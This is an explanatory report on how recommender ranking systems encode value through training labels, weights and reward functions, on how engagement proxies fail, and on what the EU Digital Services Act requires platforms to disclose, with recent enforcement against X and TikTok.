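# What Platforms Should Disclose About the Reward Functions and Training Labels of Ranking Systems

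## How a ranking system turns value into a number

A ranking system is software that orders items for a user by a computed score. Social media feeds, search engines, online shops and streaming services all use them, and a large platform runs several at once because the home feed, the sidebar and the advertisements may each need their own. The score is a single number that represents the value of showing a particular item to a particular user at a particular moment, and the items with the highest scores go to the top. The platform's staff decide which behaviour counts as a good outcome, how much each outcome counts relative to the others, and what test a new version has to pass before users get it. Legislators and researchers have begun to ask platforms to disclose these decisions, and anyone who writes or reads such a disclosure has to know where those decisions enter the system.

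Early ranking systems used simple rules. Amazon's recommender of the late 1990s suggested products that other buyers of the same item had also bought. In 2010 Facebook still ordered its feed by EdgeRank, a formula that its engineers wrote by hand. EdgeRank placed an item higher if the user had recently interacted with the person who posted it or if it was of a favoured type (photos above text, for example), and lower as it aged. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes this history. Machine learning models now predict what each user will do, but people still choose what the models should predict and, in many systems, how much each prediction counts.

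### One request, from catalogue to feed

When someone opens a video app, the platform may have billions of items to choose from and only a moment to fill the screen, so it cannot examine each one closely. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide from an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, divides the work into four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. Second, a fast, rough process gathers candidates, which are items with some chance of interesting the user. Third, the ranking stage gives every candidate a score. Finally, re-ranking changes the order for other reasons, such as keeping one source from filling the screen.

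The number of candidates varies a good deal between platforms. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* says that YouTube's candidate generation cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, while Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* gives a figure of roughly 10 to 100 reels. *OneRank* (2026) reports that the shopping platform Shopee scores up to 4,096 items per request. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the streaming service Yandex Music, where more than 15 candidate generators propose about 10,000 tracks per request, a pre-ranker keeps 3,000, and a final ranker orders them. Most of what follows concerns the final scoring, but an item that no generator proposes never gets a score.

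A ranking system scores an item in two steps. First, models predict what would happen if the user saw the item. Many of these predictions are about engagement, which here means anything a user does with an item, such as clicking, sharing or watching. Others are about the item alone, such as how likely it is to be spam, or about how the user would answer a survey question, such as Moehring and colleagues' example, "Is this item worth your time?" A function called the value model then combines the predictions into a single score. The simplest value model is a weighted sum, in which the software multiplies each prediction by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. X, then called Twitter, published such a formula in 2023, and was the first major platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

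An invented video service makes the arithmetic easier to see. It scores each video like this:

Score = P(finish) + 10 × P(share) + w × P(says "worth my time")

P(finish) is the predicted probability that the viewer watches to the end, and P(share) is the predicted probability that the viewer sends the video to someone. The last term is the predicted probability that the viewer would say the video was worth their time. The service asks a small sample of viewers this question, and a model predicts how any given viewer would answer. The team has not yet chosen the weight w. Two videos are candidates for the top place.

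| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| P(finish) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| P(share) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| P(says "worth my time") | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Score at w = 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score at w = 0.75 | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| Score at w = 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

If the service ignores the survey, A leads comfortably. If the survey counts as much as finishing, B leads. The order flips where 0.80 + 0.30w equals 0.50 + 0.70w, which is at w = 0.75. Between the first row of scores and the last, nothing about the videos, the viewer or the predictions has changed. The models could be perfectly accurate and the order would still depend on a number that somebody typed in. (The weight of 10 on sharing looks large, but sharing is rare, so it adds only 0.20 to A's score, against 0.60 from finishing.)

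Real formulas can look quite different from a sum of things users do. Shopee's, in *OneRank*, is

s = a · p_ctr · p_cvr · price + b · p_ctr · ecpm + c · relevance

where p_ctr is the predicted chance of a click and p_cvr the predicted chance of a purchase. The first term favours items likely to bring in sales revenue, the second brings in advertising income, and the third rewards a match with what the shopper searched for. Shopee tunes a, b and c "to balance user experience and business objectives". So the value in a ranking score need not be value to the person looking at the screen, or to that person alone.

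### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

The predictions usually come from supervised learning. Engineers collect records of videos the service has shown to viewers and attach a training label to each showing. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as 1 if the viewer finished the video and 0 if not. The model predicts a probability p from what the service knows about the viewer and the video, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce a penalty for wrong predictions. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses a common penalty, binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the outcome happened and −ln(1 − p) when it did not. For a prediction of 0.60, the penalty is 0.51 if the viewer finishes and 0.92 if the viewer leaves. Over many showings, the average penalty is lowest when the predictions match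 the true frequencies. A well-trained model therefore gives a good estimate of how often the labeled outcome occurs, but does not estimate anything the label leaves out.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts, for instance by choosing the next video, and a rule called the reward function then returns a number. The invented service might give 1 for a finished video and 5 if the viewer comes back the next day. Over many rounds, the system learns to make choices that maximize the total reward, without labels marking which choices are right. A video that brings a small reward now can be the better choice if it leads to larger rewards later. Designers use a discount factor to set how much later rewards count. Some commercial recommenders add reinforcement learning to ordinary supervised learning. Lipkina and colleagues note that one of them, OneRec, took its rewards from a trained model of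 users' preferences, whereas its successor, OneRec-V2, takes them directly from users' behavior.

### Where people choose

The designers of a ranking system have to decide which outcome to record. At Yandex Music, a recommended track counts as a positive example if the listener liked it or listened for a long time, and did not press dislike. Each part of that rule is a choice. A track that plays while the listener is in another room may count as a long listen, but a stricter rule would exclude many valid examples along with the false ones.

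Platforms decide separately how to combine outcomes, and that decision may not appear as weights in the final formula. Moehring and colleagues describe systems in which a neural network produces the ranking score directly. Staff first write rules that assign a value to each past behaviour, such as a like or a follow, and the network learns to predict the value of showing an item. Because the outcomes are weighted in the rules that produce the training labels, a reader who looked only at the final formula could wrongly conclude that nobody had weighted them.

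Designers must also decide how far ahead the system should look. A click arrives within seconds, but a viewer's decision to leave the service may take months, and by then it is hard to tell which videos caused it. Reinforcement learning addresses this by including later rewards. A supervised system can address it by predicting an outcome that indicates future behavior. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) links users' survey answers about single items to whether they keep returning to a social media platform, and adjusts the scores in the final ranking stage accordingly. In large-scale experiments, these adjustments improved both engagement and retention.

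Finally, a company decides which changes to release. It normally gives a new version to one group of users, leaves another group on the old one, and compares the two on a measure called the release metric. Yandex used this method to test replacing its entire sequence of generators and rankers with a single model that both proposes and ranks tracks. Each group held 8% of eligible users. The main measure was the number of active users, which Yandex defines as people who listen for at least seven minutes a day. It rose by 1.41%, and likes rose by 7.12%. Lipkina and colleagues did not measure the diversity of artists or how much of the music was new to listeners, so a company that cared most about those could not have used this experiment to justify the change.

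In the Yandex case, one model replaced the stages in that part of the service, but the same choices remained. The new model still makes several predictions per track and combines them with fixed weights. This suggests that descriptions like this one may still apply as newer systems fold the stages into one model.

### Proxies, and how they fail

No platform can measure value directly. A company may want its users to be happy and to come back, but that goal doesn't help it choose between two videos for one person at one moment, because nobody can trace that choice to its long-term effect. In Narayanan's account for the Knight First Amendment Institute, nearly all social media platforms rank mainly by engagement because they can measure it for every item a user sees. Engagement serves as a proxy for value, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place.

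*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes three steps that large companies repeatedly followed when they changed their recommenders to serve a human value. Designers notice a problem and name a concept for it, such as clickbait or healthy conversation. They turn the concept into something a computer can detect, mostly by training a model on examples that human workers or users have labelled. Then they use that measure to adjust the system. They can add it to what the system optimises in training, favour changes that improve it when deciding what to launch, or use it to raise, lower or remove particular items when the system serves results.

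The survey term in the invented service went through the same steps. Someone on the team worried that viewers were finishing videos they later regretted, and called the missing quality "time well spent". The team turned it into a survey question and trained a model to predict the answers. The weight w is the adjustment. If w = 0, the first two steps have no effect on the feed, but the company could still truthfully say that it asks users what is worth their time.

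Clickbait shows how a proxy for value can fail, and how its replacement can fail too. Early recommenders favoured the items that users were most likely to click, which rewarded striking titles over good content. YouTube ranked by clicks until 2012, and misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread until it switched to expected watch time. Other companies added dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the list, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. These measures were harder to game, but Stray and colleagues judge that simple hand-made metrics generally fail to capture even an uncontroversial idea like clickbait. Most large systems went on to use models trained on examples that people had labelled. Stray and colleagues also point out that moving from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

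Two proxies for the same thing can favor different videos. Total watch time gives long videos an advantage, since a viewer who abandons a one-hour lecture halfway has still watched for thirty minutes. The recommender in *FlexRec* (2026) instead measures interest by the share of a video that the user watched, which removes that advantage but makes it easier for very short clips to score high. Narayanan suggests that a similar effect may explain why videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after the company lifted its limit on length, since a complete viewing was a strong signal there.

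Engagement can also mislead because people react to posts they dislike. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 randomly selected X users on a standard scale of 19 personal values, then scored the posts in each user's feeds on the same scale. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The system counts an angry reply as interest and shows the user more posts like the one that provoked it. The result is good evidence that what users engage with differs from what they say they value. It is weaker evidence that the feed was bad for them, since a person may reasonably want to see views they reject, and Bernstein warns against feeds that only agree with the user.

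Platforms can also ask people directly what they value. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta now trains Facebook Reels on survey answers as well as on likes and watch time. Before the surveys, by Meta's own figure, its recommendations had only a 48.3% alignment with users' true interests, Social Media Today reported. But Meta's evidence of true interests is what users say in surveys, so the figure mostly measures how far one proxy agrees with another. Few people answer the surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Platforms can't give up proxies altogether, because they still have to sort items by something. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) observes that a rule against promoting false news does not determine which of the remaining stories a news recommender should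 put first.

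## Why oversight needs the definition of value

Every platform has to rank by some proxy for value, so its staff have to choose an objective, meaning the mix of labels, weights and rewards that the system is built to maximise. Their choice shapes every ranking and affects people who had no part in it. Outsiders cannot work out the objective from the rankings, because many objectives would produce the same feed. The argument for making platforms disclose it is that, without knowing the objective, an authority may be able to show that a feed does harm but can't trace the harm to a decision that somebody could reverse.

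### A choice that people can state

Companies often answer requests for openness by pointing out that machine learning models are hard to interpret. AI Futures' *A Policy for More Transparent Recommender Systems*, part of a 2021 series of blog posts, accepts this but argues that developers still know what they set their system to optimise and which data they gave it, because they decided both, even if they can't explain why it recommended a particular video. It therefore calls secrecy about the objective and the data "an intentional choice, not the result of technical limitations".

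The proposal would make providers describe the types of algorithm they use, their goal functions and their input data to an independent public authority. A company would have to say whether it aims to increase time on the platform or to keep paying customers, and whether it records when a user's cursor hovers over a thumbnail. AI Futures compares the burden to that of the financial reports that listed companies already file. The proposal is weakened by its exemption for trade secrets, because the invented video service could claim that its survey weight w is one, and the authority could not tell whether w was 0 or 1.

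*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) sets a stricter standard. It asks designers to state the goal and why it is worth pursuing, how they translated it into something measurable, and how well the system performs, with supporting tests. The invented service would have to explain why it pursues time well spent, disclose the survey question, label and weight w it uses to represent that goal, and report a test that compares the predicted answers with viewers' real ones. It could do all of this without interpreting the inside of a model.

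Loi and colleagues contrast their standard with explanations of single decisions. By their reasoning, a notice such as "You are seeing this because you watched cooking videos" may be accurate and even useful to the viewer, but it presupposes that past watching is a good basis for ranking, and a regulator would want to examine that assumption.

Saying that the service shows people what they want would not meet the standard either, because "what they want" has more than one meaning. An experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared an algorithm that aimed at what people actually wanted with one that aimed at what they would ideally want. The two recommended different kinds of content. People were more likely to choose the first algorithm's suggestions and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing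 to pay for the service or use it again.

The choice of objective can change a social media feed greatly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds ranked by users' chosen values with feeds ranked by engagement. It measured their similarity with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.06. Ignoring ties, that means the two feeds put a pair of posts in the same order only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. The figure ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so the choice of objective mattered much less for some feeds.

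### Many objectives, one feed

It is difficult for an outsider to work out the objective from collected feeds, because different policies can produce the same ranking. In the table for the invented service, three quite different policies all put video A above video B.

| Weight on finishing | Weight on sharing | Weight on survey | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
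| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 3.20 | 2.80 |

The top row gives no weight to the survey, the middle row gives no weight to sharing, and the bottom row gives the survey twice as much weight as finishing. A viewer would see the same thing on the screen in all three cases. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking.

More pairs of videos would rule out some of these policies, but the outsider doesn't see the predictions either. Video A may have come first because the service gives finishing a large weight, or because its model predicted that this viewer was especially likely to finish it. Behaviours also tend to be correlated. If people mostly share the videos they finish, raising the weight on either sharing or finishing lifts the same videos, and telling the two policies apart takes far more data.

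Commercial terms are even harder to detect. AI Futures' *Spilling the Recommended Beans* cites Spotify, which introduced a promotion service that favours certain tracks in its recommendations in exchange for lower royalties. A listener cannot tell from hearing such a track whether the system chose it to suit their taste or because its royalties are lower.

### Two studies of engagement as a proxy

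Researchers can still learn a good deal from feeds. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like this on Twitter.

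The results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers varied in the chronological timeline. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the engagement ranking picked, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17 SD). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. Engagement was a passable proxy for stated preference across the whole feed but a poor one for political tweets, and a company that looked only at the overall average would have missed this.

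Milli and colleagues also tested a timeline based on stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same. A test with so few tweets can't show what would happen if a platform ranked its whole catalogue this way, but it suggests that a stated-preference objective would need as much scrutiny as an engagement objective.

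The audit cannot show whether a particular weight caused any of these effects, because it compares a complete ranking system with a chronological list. In April 2023 Twitter's formula combined ten predicted behaviours, so the extra anger could have come from the weight on replies, the weight on retweets, or something outside the formula. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more often Democrats (56% against 43%).

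*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to examining a single behaviour. This is the study of 715 X users that Stanford HAI summarised. The researchers recruited participants to match quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, although the summary calls them randomly selected. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow. A language model fine-tuned on human judgements identified the values in each post, and the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

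People tended to follow accounts that reflected their values. The correlation between a person's own ranking of the values and how often those values appeared in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between a person's values and the values that the algorithm amplified was −0.15. To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at the values in the posts that people liked, reposted and replied to.

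| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts followed people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did. A platform that says only that it ranks by engagement therefore omits important information, because the quality of the proxy depends on which kinds of engagement it counts and how heavily it weights them. The result is firmer for Democrats than for users in general. In a replication, the amplification figure was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

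### From a harm to a decision

Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study. Epstein and colleagues explain how something so rare could shape the feed by citing the weights that Twitter published in 2023, which counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They could not have learned that number from the feeds themselves. It was also well over a year old when they collected their data, and nothing in the study shows that X still used it.

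The evidence about replies is also thin. The team had value labels for 961 engagement events from 149 people. If 6.8% of those events were replies, there were about 65 replies. The researchers say their explanation fits the findings but still needs a causal test.

When the study came out, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the model that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke angry reactions). 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X knew angry replies were bringing people more such posts. The month before, X had boosted the reply prediction fifteenfold for posts by friends, and by Bier's account this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The quoted post contains no data, and Bier has an interest in saying that the problem is solved because he ran the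 product. But he identified a component and a change, and an authority could ask X for the records of both. From the study alone, the authority would have had to guess whether to ask about the reply weight, the training data or how X gathers candidate posts.

### Does the template already tell us enough?

When Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023, Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that systems that optimise for engagement follow a well-known template, so the code reveals little to people who care about the system's effects. Twitter had withheld the trained models and the data behind them to protect users' privacy, so nobody outside the company could run the system to find out why it promoted a given tweet. The data also matter more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained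 on different data.

This is a good argument against relying on code, but it does not apply to the objective. Narayanan himself considers a platform's definition of engagement an essential part of transparency, and notes that a platform can release it separately from the code. Twitter had to do so because its engineers adjust the weights too often to keep them in the code. Mozilla similarly notes that outsiders understand how recommenders work in general but mostly lack insight into how a particular platform selects content.

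Twitter published its weights, but readers could still be unsure which behaviours they covered. Narayanan concluded that Twitter did not appear to predict whether a user would pause over a tweet while scrolling, but Milli and colleagues list lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes among the ten predictions. Both can be true if lingering means opening a tweet and staying there. To avoid this ambiguity, platforms should publish an exact definition of each behaviour alongside its weight.

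Narayanan also warns against inferring effects directly from a formula. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four. The tweets' reach could have grown by more or less than that, because reach also depends on how users respond. A regulator can learn from the multiplier what Twitter decided, but only experiments can measure the effects.

A record of such decisions may be more useful than code. In *Show me the algorithm*, Stray quotes a workshop participant who wanted something like court proceedings, with notes on what staff were looking at when they made each decision. Stray cautions that requiring such a record would give staff a reason to make some decisions elsewhere.

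### Users and content as causes

Another objection is that the objective does not determine what people see. *The Soap Box as a Black Box* (Leerssen, 2020) explains that users supply the posts, and that their clicks and follows train the system, which in turn changes their habits. It cites Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips, who warn that blaming "the algorithm" overrates its designers and underrates the communities that produce and seek out the content. Research on YouTube supports them. Milli and colleagues recount studies finding that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected the recommender of leading them there.

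The Epstein study gives this objection some support. X presumably applied the same formula to Democrats and Republicans, yet the results differed, perhaps because the two groups saw different posts and responded to them differently. No one could have predicted the gap from the formula alone.

In a 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. According to Nature Asia (2026), people on the algorithmic feed took up more conservative policy priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. So the ranking had an effect beyond what users brought to it. Part of that effect probably persists in the accounts people chose to follow, and an authority that knew only the current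 objective would miss it.

*An approach to sociotechnical transparency of social media algorithms using agent-based modelling* concludes that useful transparency must cover users and content as well as the algorithm. That is a reason to disclose information about users and content in addition to the objective. Users and content also respond to the objective over time. If the ranking shows angry posts to more people, those who want an audience have a reason to write them. Of all the causes involved, the objective is the one the company can change on its own.

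Food labels, which AI Futures uses as a comparison, work similarly. Researchers, journalists and health authorities can use a list of ingredients to compare products and argue about what should be in them, even though the list does not predict anyone's health and many shoppers never read it.

### What full disclosure would mean

*Maximal Transparency for Online Recommender Systems* (2026), by Dormandy, Rodriguez-R and Court, describes what transparency would look like if technology placed no limits on it. They find that transparency has many dimensions, each a matter of degree, so a platform can be very open in one respect and closed in another. They think maximal transparency is almost certainly undesirable, but they define it because people need to know what the complete version would be before they can decide how much of it to ask for, and on whose behalf.

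For the invented service, a full account of why video A came first would include the formula, the wording of the survey, the trained models, the data that trained them, and every value of w that the team tried and rejected. It might also include what the data fail to capture, such as whether viewers recorded as finishing a video had fallen asleep. Much of this would be useless to most readers, and disclosing the training data would hurt the people whom disclosure should protect, because the data record what individual viewers watched. Tech Policy Press' *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* identifies this conflict with privacy as one of the main obstacles to releasing more platform data.

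Different people also need different parts of the list. A viewer deciding whether to trust the service may need only a sentence on what it counts as a good video. A regulator investigating a complaint that the service ignores its own survey needs the value of w, the date it last changed, and the evidence the team had when they set it.

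## Start from what the law requires and what proposals add

The most detailed legal duties to explain a ranking system are in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation on online services adopted in 2022. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call it the first supranational regulation on the transparency and controllability of recommender systems. The text that the Council of the EU published defines a recommender system broadly, as any automated system that a platform uses to suggest information to users or to determine "the relative order or prominence of information displayed", including search results. This definition would cover the invented video service from its candidate generators to its final re-ranking.

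None of the articles on recommenders mentions training labels, weights or reward functions. Anyone preparing a disclosure has to infer the scope of each duty from general words such as "parameters", "design" and "logic". Platforms must disclose much more to regulators than to users.

### What platforms must tell users

Article 27 applies to every online platform that uses a recommender, apart from small companies. The platform must set out the main parameters of the system in its terms and conditions, in "plain and intelligible language", along with any options users have to change them. It must explain why the service suggests certain information, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

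Suppose the invented service writes, "We recommend videos based on what you watch, what you share and how you answer our surveys." This statement names some criteria but gives no reasons for their relative importance, so on a plain reading it meets only half of the duty. The phrase "what you watch" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that viewing history is an input to the predictions or that finishing a video is the outcome a model predicts. A service that ranked only by P(says "worth my time") could truthfully list viewing history, because its model might use that history to predict the survey answer.

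Giving honest reasons without mentioning a goal is harder. If the service explains that finishing counts most because viewers who finish videos tend to come back the next day, readers learn that it wants them back. But it could instead write that finishing "best reflects what is relevant to you", which is phrased as a reason but discloses almost nothing. Article 27 does not expressly require platforms to state the goal. A bare list of signals probably does not satisfy the article, but a list with vague reasons might pass until the European Commission or a court decides otherwise.

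"Relative importance" is ambiguous too. With w = 1, the invented service could measure it in at least three ways.

| Measure of importance | Finishing | Sharing | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the formula | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Points added to video A's score | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Gap between the two videos | 0.20 in favour of A | 0.10 in favour of A | 0.40 in favour of B |

Sharing has the largest weight, finishing adds the most to A's score, and the survey puts B first. The service could defend any of the three as its most important criterion, so a useful disclosure has to state which measure of importance it uses.

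Because the parameters belong in the terms and conditions, they also fall under Article 14 of the DSA, which requires platforms to inform users of significant changes to those terms. A service that published the value of w there might have to announce a change from 1 to 0.1, while one that listed only "survey answers" could make the same change without editing the text. This gives companies a reason to stay vague.

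An assessment on Verfassungsblog (2023) called Article 27 "some progress" when details of how recommendations work were still scarce. More precise rules could come from Article 44, under which the Commission must support voluntary standards for presenting the main parameters, or from enforcement. On 17 February 2026, the Commission opened proceedings against the clothing retailer Shein, partly to examine whether it discloses its main ranking parameters (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). A decision could show how much detail is enough.

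### An option without profiling

Article 38 adds a duty for very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. If a platform offers several options for ordering content, Article 27 also requires it to let people switch between them directly from the place where they see the ranked items.

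Article 38 limits the data the system may use but not the objective it optimizes. The invented service could comply with a feed ordered by the proportion of all viewers who finish each video. That feed would need no profile of the person watching, but it would still reward finishing and leave out the survey. A viewer who switched because they disliked ranking by engagement would still get a feed ranked by engagement. A chronological feed would avoid this, but Article 38 doesn't require one. The article also adds no duty to disclose labels, weights or rewards.

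### Risk reports

Articles 34 and 35 deal with systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors or people's well-being. A very large platform must assess these risks, including how the design of its recommenders influences them. It must also adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, which may include testing and adapting its recommenders. Under Article 42, it must publish the results within three months of receiving each independent audit report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but must send regulators the complete version and explain what it removed.

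These duties cover the objective only where it affects a risk. If a large weight on replies spreads posts that provoke anger, an assessment that left out the weight would be hard to call diligent. But the law does not list what a report must contain, so a platform can write a long one without describing what its system optimises.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's 2025 report treats "Concentrated Content", meaning repeated videos on themes that TikTok's rules allow but that may harm people who see many of them. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what someone sees. But the report gives a single set of ratings to all "Online Engagement Risks", which also include dangerous challenges and extended use. It rates them medium-high in severity and likely to occur, with a medium risk remaining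 after TikTok's countermeasures. Readers can't tell how much the recommender contributes to these ratings.

TikTok's main countermeasure is a set of "dispersion" models that break up runs of similar videos. According to Isola, TikTok does not disclose how much repetition these models allow, and writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that the remaining risk is medium. But dispersion works on videos that TikTok does not remove, so those figures cannot show whether a viewer still gets a fifth video on the same sad theme. To test the claim, a reader would need the repetition threshold and an experiment measuring exposure with and without the models.

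A platform can also leave an entire system out of its reports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the service. She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. Her argument is about the chatbot, but the same problem could arise with ranking. If a company runs separate recommenders for its home feed, sidebar and search results, readers can't tell whether its account of the objective is complete unless it identifies each one.

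Article 34 also requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. These documents may be more useful than the published report. If the invented service tested three values of w while assessing harm to teenagers, they would presumably include the test results.

### What regulators can demand

Article 40 is the closest the DSA comes to requiring platforms to explain the objective. If the Commission or the national regulator in the country where a very large platform is established asks, the company must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems, including its recommenders. Explaining the design and logic of the invented service would probably require disclosing its label definitions, its formula and the value of w. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, the explanation would have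 to include the reward function. "Testing" should cover the experiments that decide which versions go live.

The Commission can check such an explanation against the system itself. Article 69 lets its officials enter a company's premises, examine records, question staff and require access to algorithms. Under Article 72, it can order access to databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts and make a company retain documents. It can fine a company up to 1% of worldwide turnover for refusing an inspection, defying an Article 72 order or giving misleading answers to a formal request for information, and up to 6% for breaching the main duties.

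These powers cover labels, weights, rewards and release metrics, but they produce disclosure only when someone uses them. The invented service would not have to send a regulator the value of w every time it changed. If the regulator asked a general question about "signals", it might get a general answer and never learn that the weight on the survey was zero. Most of what it receives is also confidential, so a reply under Article 40 does not tell users or the press what the feed optimises.

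Researchers have narrower rights. A national regulator can grant them "vetted" status and require a very large platform to give them data for studying systemic risks or the measures against them. The company has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. The Commission's 2025 rules on these requests give the results of A/B tests (experiments like the one at Yandex Music) as an example of data researchers may seek. But platforms have to explain the design and logic of their systems only to regulators, so a researcher might get experimental results without an explanation of why the company chose the measure used.

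Article 40 also gives qualifying researchers access to data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. They can use this data to study the effects of a feed, but they can't tell from this data alone which objective produced a ranking, because several objectives can produce the same one.

### The Commission's case against X

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it gave X until 15 February to hand over internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it, according to Reuters' *EU steps up probe into Musk's X, days ahead of Trump inauguration* (2025). It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes to its algorithms through the end of 2025, as eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* records. This was close to a compulsory change log, but X only had to preserve documents, not write an account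 of each change.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Pingen lists three grounds: the misleading design of the blue checkmark, which users could buy without any meaningful check of their identity; defects in X's public archive of advertisements; and the failure to give researchers effective access to public data. None of these concerned ranking, so the fine sets no precedent for how much a platform must disclose about its objective, although the ground on data access affects who can study its feeds.

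On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a new investigation into Grok and extended its 2023 proceedings on X's recommenders (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extended proceedings cover whether X has assessed and mitigated all systemic risks from its recommenders, including the effects of its "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system" (quoted in CGTN, *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems*, 2026). The switch matters for disclosure because documents about the old formula may be a poor guide to the new system.

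In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan from X to correct the breaches behind the fine. The plan does not cover ranking because the breaches did not concern it. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes better search in the advertising archive and quicker, free access to public data for researchers. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission approved it after clarifying several points for X. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

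X and its owner Elon Musk are asking the EU's General Court to annul the December 2025 decision. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to intervene on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend its position (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Grok investigation was still undecided in early December.

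### The finding against TikTok's feed

The Commission went further with TikTok on 6 November 2026, when it reached the preliminary view that the company had neither properly assessed nor mitigated the tendency of its "For You" feed to draw people into "rabbit holes". The more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Officials called it the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok disputes the finding and can still contest the evidence.

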